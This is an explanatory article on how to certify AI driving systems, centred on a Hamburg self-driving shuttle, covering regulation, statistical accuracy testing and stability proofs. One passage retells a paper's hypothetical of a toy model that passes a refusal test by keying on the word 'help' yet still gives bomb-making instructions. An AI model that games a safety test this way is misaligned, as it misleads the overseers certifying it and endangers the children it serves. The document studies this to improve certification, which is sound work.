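# Certifying AI systems by the risk they pose to people around them

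## What certification means and who is at risk

Certification of an AI system is a formal finding that the system meets stated requirements. An authority, an independent body or the maker itself can make that finding. Certification matters most where software controls something heavy moving among people, as in automated cars and shuttles, emergency brakes and some aircraft functions. Everyone the system could injure is at risk, which for a road vehicle includes pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles as well as its own passengers. Road safety law has traditionally had one set of rules for the vehicle and another for the driver, who must pass a test and is then responsible for how they drive. Neither set fits an automated vehicle, because the vehicle is also the driver, and the International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) concludes that such vehicles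 need their own regulatory arrangements.

Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia and Hamburg's transit company Hochbahn are each testing ten self-driving buses in the city, and more than 1,000 residents can book rides with Moia, according to Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet* of 3 December 2026. Moia's passengers board at designated stops inside a zone that began at about four square miles, as Popa (2026) reported in *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*. Every bus still carries a safety driver. Suppose the maker of such a shuttle asks to remove the safety driver and run the vehicle along one particular city street with parked cars and a pedestrian crossing. The authority must specify what evidence it wants before it agrees. It could ask for a test score, a mathematical proof or a few million kilometres of driving, and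 each would be evidence of something different.

### Who issues the certificate

In Germany, the request goes to several offices. Under the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) first approves the vehicle, then the responsible state authority (or the motorway company) approves the area where it may operate, and finally the vehicle is registered in the ordinary way. A commercial service also needs a permit under passenger transport law (Kizilirmak, *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, 2026).

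The KBA handles type approval, which EU vehicle law (EUR-Lex, 2024) defines as the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component satisfies the relevant provisions. The maker applies before sale. For a driverless vehicle, it must supply a description of the vehicle, an assessment of the company that includes its production controls, and further documents specific to autonomous driving, according to KBA's *National type approval for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*. Approving operating areas has also proved hard. When Germany published a guideline for assessing them, none had yet been approved for regular operation, and AustriaTech's *Guideline for operational area approval in Germany published* gives the complexity of the process as a main reason.

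American federal law relies on self-certification instead. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets performance standards for specific aspects of a vehicle, and makers must certify that their vehicles comply, a system NHTSA contrasts with type approval abroad. The agency issues no permit before sale, but it can investigate and order recalls afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) notes that the standards mostly assume a human driver, and NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) mentions performance requirements for automated driving only as work the agency has begun. A car with a steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet every federal standard even though none of them measures how well its software drives.

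A vehicle without those controls cannot comply, so its maker must apply for an exemption. Amazon's Zoox obtained the first exemption for paid robotaxi rides in July 2026, as Claims Journal reported in *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). The missing steering wheel, rather than the software that replaces the driver, triggers the federal review. States fill part of the gap. In August 2026 Nevada's transport regulator allowed Tesla up to 5,000 driverless vehicles in Clark County in the first year, and Waymo and Aviari up to 1,000 each, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

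The Nevada permits are valid only within each system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its makers designed it for. According to DLR, the German Aerospace Center, these conditions include geography, time of day, surroundings and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. The shuttle's ODD might be limited to a few mapped streets, at up to 30 km/h, in daylight and without snow. Evidence gathered within those limits does not show how safely the shuttle would drive on a snowy evening.

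### From camera image to injury

The shuttle's automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within the ODD. The International Transport Forum divides its work into perception, planning and control. Cameras and other sensors collect raw data. A trained neural network, a program that learns from examples, locates and labels the objects in each image. The system combines these into a model of the scene with each object's position and direction of movement. A planner then picks a path and a speed, and the controls steer and brake to follow them. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe the same loop for an automatic emergency brake, and note that sensing often uses a trained network while planning more often uses conventional software.

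Whether the network's output leads to an injury also depends on the brakes, the road surface and the other people, who may jump back or may not be looking. In an idealised example, the shuttle travels at 30 km/h, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and has a camera that delivers ten images a second. A person steps out 15 metres ahead and stands still. Braking from that speed takes about 7 metres. If the network misses the person in the first nine images, the shuttle rolls on for 7.5 metres, brakes, and stops half a metre short. If it misses the person in the first fifteen, the shuttle hits them at 24 km/h. With the same fifteen misses at an initial speed of 20 km/h, the shuttle stops more than 3 metres away.

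False detections can also hurt people. If a network reports an object that is not there, which Rueß and Burton call a "ghost" object, the shuttle may brake hard on a clear road. A standing passenger could fall, or the car behind could hit the shuttle. The International Transport Forum warns that the following driver tends to be held liable for such a collision, so crash statistics can hide the role of the unexpected braking.

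Rueß and Burton state the requirement for the whole vehicle as a formula. The emergency braking function *EB* is safe if *EB*(*S*) ⊆ *S*, where *S* is the set of situations that engineers know to be safe. This means that a manoeuvre that begins inside *S* never leads out of it. The formula constrains where the vehicle ends up among other road users, not the share of images that are labelled correctly. Its weakness is that nobody can draw the boundary of *S* with certainty on an open street.

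Accuracy is the share of correct outputs on a test sample. For detecting people, the most important figure is recall, the share of the people present whom the network finds. A network that misses one person in 15 of 150 images has a recall of 90 percent whether the misses are scattered or consecutive, although in the shuttle example above only consecutive misses lead to a collision. Perturbations are changes to the input, such as glare, noise or a few altered pixels. A network is stable if its output stays the same under a specified range of perturbations. Stability does not imply correctness, since a network that labelled every image "empty road" would be perfectly stable.

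Robustness is broader. It is the ability to keep performing acceptably when conditions are disturbed or unfamiliar. The International Transport Forum's glossary extends this to "under any circumstances", which would include situations that aren't on any list of perturbations, such as encountering a pedestrian in a carnival costume.

A hazard is a behaviour or condition of the system that can lead to injury, here failing to brake for someone on the crossing or braking hard when no one is there. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Accuracy and stability usually describe the network, whereas risk depends on the shuttle and the street it runs on. Lowering the speed limit from 30 to 20 km/h therefore reduced the risk without changing the network. Rueß and Burton likewise suggest that engineers who cannot make an AI function itself predictable first restrict it to reduce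 the severity of harm or people's exposure to it.

### Why older software certification does not carry over

Aviation has the clearest model of conventional software certification. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes how developers following DO-178C, the guidance for software on board aircraft, link every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code and the test results. The links run both ways, so a reviewer can pick any line and find the requirement it serves, and every line must serve one. Developers also measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, because an unexercised part may contain a function that nobody asked for. Neither check works on a trained network. No particular lines implement the requirement "recognise a pedestrian". The code is a long series of multiplications and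 additions, much the same in a network that finds pedestrians as in one that finds runways, and the difference lies in the weights, which are numbers produced by training. Full coverage takes almost no effort to achieve and gives a reviewer very little information. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) cites a case in which one randomly picked input exercised 100 percent of the code.

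Engineers write down the assumptions behind conventional software, so reviewers can dispute them, but a trained network's assumptions are implicit in its architecture and training data, as Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*. If the shuttle's training images contain hardly any wheelchair users, no line of code records the omission. If a maker buys a validated network and adapts it to Hamburg, the further training changes the weights, and Ullrich and colleagues hold that this makes the earlier validation obsolete.

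Rueß and Burton add that the older methods assume that a human can take over, that the system behaves regularly enough to test, and that engineers can specify its surroundings in advance. None of these assumptions is secure for a driverless shuttle on a public street. They conclude that neither DO-178C nor ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures in electronic systems, can readily apply to AI. As a partial workaround, engineers can pair the network with a simple conventional controller and a monitor that checks each proposed action and switches to the simple controller if the action looks unsafe. An assessor can then examine the monitor and the switch by the old methods. Rueß and Burton expect this to work only for a rather small class of functions, and the monitor still needs a reliable way to detect people.

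Aviation's standards bodies have come to a similar view of the gap. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019, and SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* set out why existing standards are not reliable for AI. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish a replacement in June 2026, according to SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Earlier advice from the European aviation regulator EASA, summarised in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), shows the direction of the change. Under that advice, assessors should examine the data, the learning process and the finished model separately. Developers should also be able to trace the data to its origins, so traceability remains but leads back to images instead of lines of code.

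### What the certificate should attest

The authority in the shuttle case therefore needs something other than traceable code to rely on, and engineers and regulators have proposed five answers.

- It could certify measured accuracy, for example the share of pedestrians whom the network finds in a large and representative set of images.
- It could demand a mathematical proof of stability, showing that no perturbation within a specified range changes the network's output.
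- It could require a bound on the failure rate, so that dangerous failures occur less often than a fixed number per hour or per kilometre, with a stated level of confidence.
- It could ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that starts from the ways in which the shuttle might injure someone, which is where standards for hazard analysis come in.
- It could go by the record on the road and compare the injuries that occur in service with those that human drivers cause over similar distances.

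Real regimes combine these approaches. The International Transport Forum wants simulation, trials in controlled environments and tests in real traffic before approval, followed by compulsory incident reporting. Germany assesses the vehicle and the operating area separately. The United States uses self-certification alongside state permits and a federal order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Regimes differ partly because experts disagree. The Congressional Research Service found in March 2026 that universities, research institutes and developers had reached no consensus on how to assess the safety of automated vehicles, so their benchmarks and findings varied.

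## The case for certifying measured accuracy

A tester can measure how often a network misses people by showing it pictures of people and counting the misses. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that such a count, done properly, should be central to every AI certificate. Nessler works at the Software Competence Center Hagenberg in Austria, Hochreiter at Johannes Kepler University Linz and Doms at the certification company TÜV Austria. They wrote while the EU was drafting its AI Act, which they thought demanded a huge volume of documents but no definite level of performance. They have a commercial interest, since TÜV Austria sells a certificate that it developed with the other two institutions, but their argument rests on textbook statistics.

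### What the proposal requires

The maker must first define the application domain precisely enough for someone to draw random samples from it. Nessler and colleagues call the result the technical distribution. Nobody can write a formula for it on a city street, so they ask for written instructions for collecting one random sample at a time. Independent engineers who know the field should all understand these instructions in the same way. For the Hamburg shuttle, the instructions might be to pick a random second from the past year's operating hours, pick a vehicle at random, take the image from its front camera and keep it if it shows a person within 40 metres.

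The technical distribution specifies more than an ODD does, because it also sets how often each permitted condition occurs. Two sets of test images can both fall within the shuttle's ODD and still give different recall because one has more images taken in low sun.

The next step is to set minimum performance requirements, which have to follow from a risk analysis. Engineers who analyse the risks of a conventional machine usually treat the likelihood of each failure as given. Nessler and colleagues instead use the analysis to set a target for the likelihood of a network error. The analysts decide how much risk is acceptable and work back to the share of people the network may fail to detect. The paper does not explain how to do this for a particular product, and it is difficult for a vehicle because the target depends on how errors lead to injuries.

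The last requirement is a test on independent random samples from the domain. No information about these samples may reach the training process, whether through similar training images or through what the engineers know. Nessler and colleagues call any breach of this rule cheating. They reject fixed test sets for certification because once a set is commercially important, nobody can rule out that some of it has influenced training. The tester has to draw new images for each product, and again whenever the maker changes the network.

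They admit that this takes a lot of effort. Testers may use synthetic images or sample critical situations more heavily if they can justify it mathematically. If dusk makes up 5 percent of the shuttle's driving but half of the test images, for example, the tester has to give each dusk image less weight when calculating the overall miss rate.

### Why documents are no substitute

Small changes in the training settings or the random starting values can produce a very different network. Even if a network handles three or four similar images correctly, it may fail on another that lies between them. Nessler and colleagues conclude from this that nobody can work out a network's performance from an account of how its developers built it. They compare it to a knife that was developed on apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons but squashes crooked cucumbers. Trying the knife on randomly chosen vegetables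 would have revealed the problem, which even a thorough record of its development would have missed.

Nessler and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training data. Requiring representative training images does not guarantee a fair or accurate network, because some images influence training more than others. Developers often get better results by adding unusual cases on purpose. Nessler and colleagues call rules that restrict the design of the training set "at best futile and at worst counterproductive".

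That goes further than their argument requires. Records of the training data are a poor basis for estimating recall, but an assessor can use them to spot groups of people who are too rare to appear often in a random test. The assessor also needs records of how the maker kept the test images separate from the training images, because a score of 99 percent doesn't show whether the engineers had already seen the test images. Nessler and colleagues do ask for credible documentation of the domain, the requirements and the test, and they rank logging and human oversight as important but secondary.

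### What 100 misses in 10,000 images show

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 random images from the shuttle's domain, each showing one person, and the network misses 100 of them. The estimated miss rate is 1 percent, and the estimated recall is 99 percent. Another 10,000 images would give a slightly different number, and a confidence interval expresses how different it might be. With *p* for the estimated miss rate and *n* for the number of images, the usual 95 percent interval is

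*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.01 ± 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99/10,000) ≈ 0.01 ± 0.002.

The 95 percent interval for the miss rate is therefore about 0.8 to 1.2 percent, which corresponds to recall of about 98.8 to 99.2 percent. The "95 percent" means that if testers repeated the test many times with new images, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate.

Whether the network passes depends on the miss rate the risk analysis allowed beforehand. If the limit was 1.5 percent, the network passes comfortably. If it was 1 percent, the test has not shown compliance, even though the estimate is exactly 1 percent, because the true rate could just as well be a little higher. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent would require the network to miss at most 83 of the 10,000 people. Halving the width of the interval takes 40,000 images, and measuring very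 rare failures takes far larger samples.

The result shows only that, in this domain, this version of the network misses the person in roughly 1 percent of images that show one. This also assumes that the images are independent. The shuttle's camera takes ten images a second, so a tester could collect 10,000 in under 17 minutes, but many would show the same people. Suppose the set consisted of 20 consecutive images of each of 500 people, and the network either found a person in all 20 or missed them in all 20. The 100 missed images would then represent only five missed people. The estimate would still be 1 percent, but an exact calculation for 5 misses in 500 gives an interval from about 0.3 to 2.3 percent.

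An average can also hide a group that the network handles badly. If 200 of the 10,000 images show wheelchair users and the network misses 20 of them, its miss rate for wheelchair users is 10 percent, with an interval from about 6 to 15 percent. For everyone else it is 0.8 percent, so the overall rate is still 1 percent. The proposal can address this by setting a separate minimum for each risk, but only if somebody thinks of wheelchair users before the test and includes enough images of them.

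Because every image in the example contains a person, the result does not show how often the network reports people who are not there. It also does not cover snow, another city or the next software update. It does not show how many people the shuttle would hit, because that depends on when the misses occur and what the rest of the vehicle does.

### What the EU AI Act asks

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, passed in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Makers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, its maker must limit the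 risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. The cybersecurity paragraph covers attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err.

Article 15 does not specify a minimum accuracy, a metric or a sampling method. Article 9 requires makers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, which is close to what Nessler and colleagues wanted, but makers choose the thresholds themselves. The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. A maker who follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply.

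Those standards are late. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, and the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The first standard, published in October 2026, covers quality management at organisations that provide AI systems. The others were still in development, so makers have no harmonised standard for measuring accuracy or robustness. A quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, which Nessler and colleagues consider insufficient evidence on its own. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards are drafted, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

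The missing standards are one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and left the wording of Article 15 unchanged. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. They will apply from 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027, to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I.

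Even in August 2028, Article 15 will not apply directly to the Hamburg shuttle. Makers of medical devices, which are in Section A of Annex I, will have to comply with the article itself. Motor vehicles and civil aviation, which already have type approval and similar procedures, are in Section B. Under the amended Article 2(2), only the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, a new article on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112 apply to Section B products. The shuttle's driving system can therefore count as high-risk without its maker having to meet the Act's accuracy requirement.

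*Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a summary by the European transport technology partnership ERTICO, gives vehicle safety components as an example of products that face high-risk obligations from August 2028. For type-approved vehicles, this example does not fit the text of Article 2(2).

The accuracy requirement can still affect vehicles indirectly. Articles 102 to 109 amend sector laws, including those for vehicles and aviation, so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. These amendments have applied since 27 July 2026. The European Union expects the sector laws to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course" but sets no date for vehicles. For machinery, which the Omnibus moved from Section A to Section B, the Commission must adopt equivalent requirements that apply by 2 August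 2028.

The new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world trials of Section B products to check them against Articles 8 to 15. If Germany adopted the necessary framework, the shuttle's maker could agree a test plan with the authority and measure the vehicle against Article 15 on the street before any vehicle rule required it to comply.

### Do test results carry over to the street?

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that test scores cannot justify a safety certificate for a trained network. They compare this with crash testing, where a car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h should also withstand a slower one, because force is mass times acceleration and a slower car decelerates less. A tester can therefore use physics to infer the results of many crashes from one. There is no comparable theory for a trained network, so in their view its results on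 the test cases are not enough to infer with certainty how it will do on others.

Stanovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. A regulator tests it on a list of dangerous and harmless requests, and the toy classifies them all correctly. But every dangerous request on the list happens to contain the word "help", and the toy has learned to react to that word alone. It would pass the test and still give bomb-making instructions to a child whose request didn't include "help". Real networks have learned similar shortcuts, including one cited in the paper that labelled every sports picture as tennis. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour, and that a human should oversee every high-risk use. Under that rule, the shuttle would have to keep its safety driver however well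 it performed.

The objection applies much less to a random sample from a defined domain than to a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of chosen cases. If the tester drew requests at random from those that children actually make to the toy, dangerous requests without the word "help" would turn up about as often as they do in use, and the toy's failures on them would lower its measured accuracy. The tester wouldn't need to know why the toy failed, just as a pollster can estimate a party's share of the vote without knowing why people support it.

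Stanovsky and colleagues answer the suggestion that benchmarks could represent real use by arguing that developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes will fit it to the quirks of the test. That is a good argument against reusing test sets, and Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for much the same reason. Testing on images drawn after training has ended avoids most of the problem, but repeated attempts still raise the chance that a poor network passes. A network whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit has about a 5 percent chance of passing a test at 95 percent confidence. If its maker submits 20 slightly different versions, all equally poor, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent, even with new images each time. An authority would therefore have to count failed attempts and demand stronger evidence after each one.

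Nessler and colleagues cite randomised medical trials as proof that researchers can measure whether something works without deriving it from theory. Stanovsky and colleagues reply, in effect, that researchers use pharmacology to decide which patients a trial needs. Both are partly right. A trial can show that a drug worked for its participants, but expecting it to work for the next patient also relies on knowing how patients differ.

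The shuttle has the same difficulty. A tester can sample the street only as it has been, and next year it may have a new type of cargo bike or a building site that pushes pedestrians into the road. A theory of how the network recognises people might show whether such a change matters. Without one, the authority has to measure again. The test images also depend on who was driving. A human driver who slows down early near the crossing collects different images from a shuttle that does not, so images from a manually driven van may be a poor guide. Nessler and colleagues accept that such gaps between test data and real use are an unsolved problem for certification.

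They also concede that measured accuracy does not cover deliberate attacks. Someone who puts a specially designed sticker on a sign, or alters a few pixels in the camera's image, creates an input that random sampling from ordinary traffic would almost never produce. A network can have a recall of 99 percent in ordinary traffic and still fail on nearly every image an attacker has prepared.

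## The case for certifying stability by proof

Changing one pixel of a dashboard photograph to green can make a neural network classify a red traffic light as green. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, concede that this example is artificial but also point to production cars that misread a speed sign after someone altered the digit 3. Accuracy tests on random street images rarely reveal such failures, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang want provable guarantees for critical decisions. A certificate would cover each test image and every image in a specified neighbourhood around it.

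Testing alone cannot cover such a neighbourhood. A colour image of only 10 × 10 pixels has 300 colour values, each with 256 possible levels. If each value can rise by one level, fall by one or stay the same, the image has 3³⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10¹⁴³. A proof has to cover all of them at once.

### What the proof has to show

Let *x* be an image, written as a list of numbers, and let ε be the largest change allowed. The network is stable at *x* if

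for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε, class(*x*′) = class(*x*).

The double bars stand for a distance between images. A common choice is the largest change in any single colour value, which lets every value change by up to ε at once. The largest ε for which the statement holds is the maximal safe radius at *x*. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use a stricter version, in which every *x*′ must receive the correct label, not just the label the network gave *x*.

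The international standard for such proofs is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), known by its number, 24029-2. It covers four properties:

- **Stability** is the extent to which the output remains the same when the input changes. An assessor can check whether the variation stays under a threshold, or look for the largest region in which the output is stable.
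- **Sensitivity** is the extent to which the output varies when the input changes.
- **Relevance** ranks the inputs by their effect on the output. For the Hamburg shuttle, an assessor might check that the pixels showing a pedestrian matter more than those showing the shop window behind.
- **Reachability** concerns whether an AI agent can get into a particular set of states in a given environment, such as the shuttle standing on the crossing with a person in front of it.

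Reachability comes closest to Rueß and Burton's requirement that a braking manoeuvre never leads from a safe situation to an unsafe one. The other three properties describe the network's inputs and outputs, and most work on proofs deals with stability.

ISO/IEC also distinguishes local from global guarantees. A local guarantee might establish that a picture of a car keeps the label "car" under any rotation of up to 5 degrees. It applies only to that picture. A global guarantee holds for all possible inputs, but someone has to define what a valid input is, which is hard when the inputs are pixels. An attempt to prove either kind of guarantee can end with a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

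Part 3 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), deals with statistical methods. The version dated 8 December 2025 was a draft circulated for comment and not yet an international standard. Under the draft, developers must first specify and justify which perturbations the system should withstand. They then measure how much performance drops under each perturbation separately and under meaningful combinations, such as low sun and rain. Sampling can explore a much wider range of conditions than a proof can, but it yields an estimate. Methods like RoMA, which calculate the probability that a random perturbation changes the answer, also yield estimates.

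### Interval propagation by hand

The simplest way to prove stability is to replace every number in the network's calculation with a range. Suppose a toy network receives the brightness of two patches of an image, *x*₁ and *x*₂. It has two hidden neurons and one output score:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)
*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)
*s* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ − 0.8

The network reports a person if *s* is above zero. The function max(0, ·), called ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For the image (0.6, 0.4), *h*₁ is 1.0, *h*₂ is 0.2 and *s* is 1.0, so the network reports a person.

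Now let each brightness change by up to 0.1.

1. The inputs become ranges: *x*₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and *x*₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. ReLU changes nothing here, so *h*₁ has the same range.
3. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is smallest at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and largest at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 0.4.
4. The lowest possible score combines the smallest *h*₁ with the largest *h*₂: 2 × 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.8 = 0.4.

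Since 0.4 is above zero, the network reports a person for every image in the neighbourhood. Four lines of arithmetic have covered infinitely many images. Larger neighbourhoods give different results:

| Allowed change ε | Lower bound from intervals | True lowest score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Proof |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | No conclusion |
| 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.2 | Counterexample at (0.3, 0.1) |

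At ε = 0.2 the network is stable, but the intervals are too loose to prove it. Step 4 combines the smallest *h*₁, which requires *x*₁ = 0.4, with the largest *h*₂, which requires *x*₁ = 0.8, and no image has both values. For this toy network, intervals can prove stability only up to a change of about 0.17, whereas the true maximal safe radius is 0.25. The method is sound, because whatever it proves is true, but incomplete, because it cannot prove some true claims. At ε = 0.3, the intervals alone would again be inconclusive, and someone would have to search for the counterexample.

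The bounds get looser with each layer. Better methods use straight-line bounds to describe each neuron in terms of the inputs, which keeps part of the connection between *h*₁ and *h*₂. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give an example of a network with four hidden neurons in which one neuron can reach at most 6. Plain intervals give an upper limit of 8, and straight-line bounds give 7.

### Exact proofs and the size of the network

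An exact method avoids the looseness by splitting the problem into cases. Every ReLU neuron either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard solvers can check it. The number of cases doubles with each neuron whose state can vary, so 300 such neurons give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical solvers rule out most of them without examining each one, but in the worst case the running time still grows exponentially.

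The best-known exact proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its table of manoeuvres took up about two gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers, so researchers compressed it into 45 neural networks with 300 hidden neurons each. Each network receives five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford built a solver called Reluplex to check the networks. One requirement was that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, and Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the requirement applied. For a different requirement it found a counterexample that a random test could easily have missed.

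These proofs covered whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds, which was possible because the inputs were few and had a physical meaning. For example, "directly ahead and approaching" translates into limits on an angle and a heading. Nobody can write similar limits on pixel values that mean "a person is on the crossing", so proofs about a camera network cover only small changes to particular images.

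Verifiers have since become much faster. By 2025 the benchmarks at the annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition included image classifiers with millions of parameters alongside the old ACAS Xu networks. The size of network a verifier can handle depends on ε and on how many neurons can switch state within the neighbourhood. A verifier may therefore handle a large network with a tiny ε and fail on a much smaller one with a wider ε.

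Engineers therefore combine methods. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) examines a network that predicts stresses in an aircraft structure from the loads on it, with 216 inputs, 81 outputs and 165 neurons in two hidden layers. The first step was an adversarial attack, which searches for counterexamples. Linear bounds then settled most of the cases where the attack found none, and an exact solver settled the few that remained. About 45 percent of the 1,000 test points were unstable, meaning that a permitted change in the loads pushed a predicted stress outside its allowed range. The attack had already found all of these failures, so the slower steps contributed only the proof that the other points were stable.

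### Randomised smoothing

For networks too large for such analysis, another technique needs no knowledge of the network's interior. The user adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that this majority vote is stable within a radius that anyone can calculate:

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

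Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*A is the probability of the most common answer and *p*B that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.326 and −2.326, so

*R* = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

The formula comes from a worst case. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image, with 99 percent of the cloud on the "person" side of a boundary. The cloud moves with the image, and the vote changes soonest if the boundary is a flat plane and the image moves straight towards it. For 99 percent of the cloud to lie on one side, the plane must be 2.326 standard deviations from the centre. The standard deviation is 0.5, so the distance is again 1.16.

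This radius uses a different measure of distance from the toy example, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 30,000 colour values, so a perturbation of size 1.16 spread evenly over them changes each by only 0.0067, which is less than two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. A perturbation of the same size could also turn one colour value in one pixel from dark to fully bright.

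The method has three drawbacks. First, the guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original network, so the shuttle would have to run the vote while driving. With 1,000 noisy copies per image and ten images a second, it would have to run the network 10,000 times a second. Second, the probabilities are estimated from a sample, so the proof holds only with a stated confidence. If the network labels all of 10,000 noisy copies "person", a tester can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence only that *p*A is at least about 0.9993, which limits the radius to 1.6. Third, noise with σ = 0.5 makes an image extremely grainy. More noise gives a larger radius for the same *p*A, but it also hides small and distant pedestrians, so accuracy tends to fall.

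### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation regulators have gone further than road regulators in requiring stability, but neither of the two largest demands a proof for every decision. The European regulator, EASA, bases its guidance on "learning assurance", which means systematically finding and correcting errors in the learning process until the network meets its requirements and performs adequately on new and disturbed inputs. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares this with the American approach. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, all of which would benefit from a single set of rules.

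Under the EASA guidance, a maker must choose performance measures and test the network on independent data that reflect operating conditions. It must also give quantified bounds on how well the network will perform on new inputs, and show that the network withstands noise, small perturbations and abnormal situations. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect makers to do this with both extensive tests and theoretical analysis. EASA is exploring formal proofs, among other methods. Its *MLEAP Project* (2023) set out to align the agency's definitions of robustness with the ISO/IEC 24029 series.

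The guidance also addresses changes made to a network after a proof on a laboratory computer. Engineers often round a network's weights or rearrange its calculations so that it runs on the aircraft's hardware, and the altered network may respond differently near a decision boundary. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a W-shaped process in which developers prepare the data, train the network and evaluate it, then install it on the target hardware and verify the required properties again. A stability proof for the shuttle would likewise have to apply to the version in the vehicle.

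EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. It published a first proposal in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had yet to respond to the comments as of September, and that a second proposal is meant to adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a new version of its guidance for comment, which for the first time explores advanced automation, where a human may not be present at all.

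The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual projects instead. Collins Aerospace, for example, proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. The company and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance and recorded the agreement in a document called an issue paper. The FAA also focuses more on the finished network than on how its developers produced it. It has described six characteristics that makers should turn into requirements: precision, behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to input perturbations, and completeness of the data. Sensitivity is the closest of these to stability, but the FAA treats it as a quantity to measure and limit, and has set no general threshold.

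The two regulators hope to reach agreement through the joint standard ED-324/ARP6983, which is still a draft and due at the end of 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September 2025. The FAA objects that the draft emphasises the development process over the deployed network.

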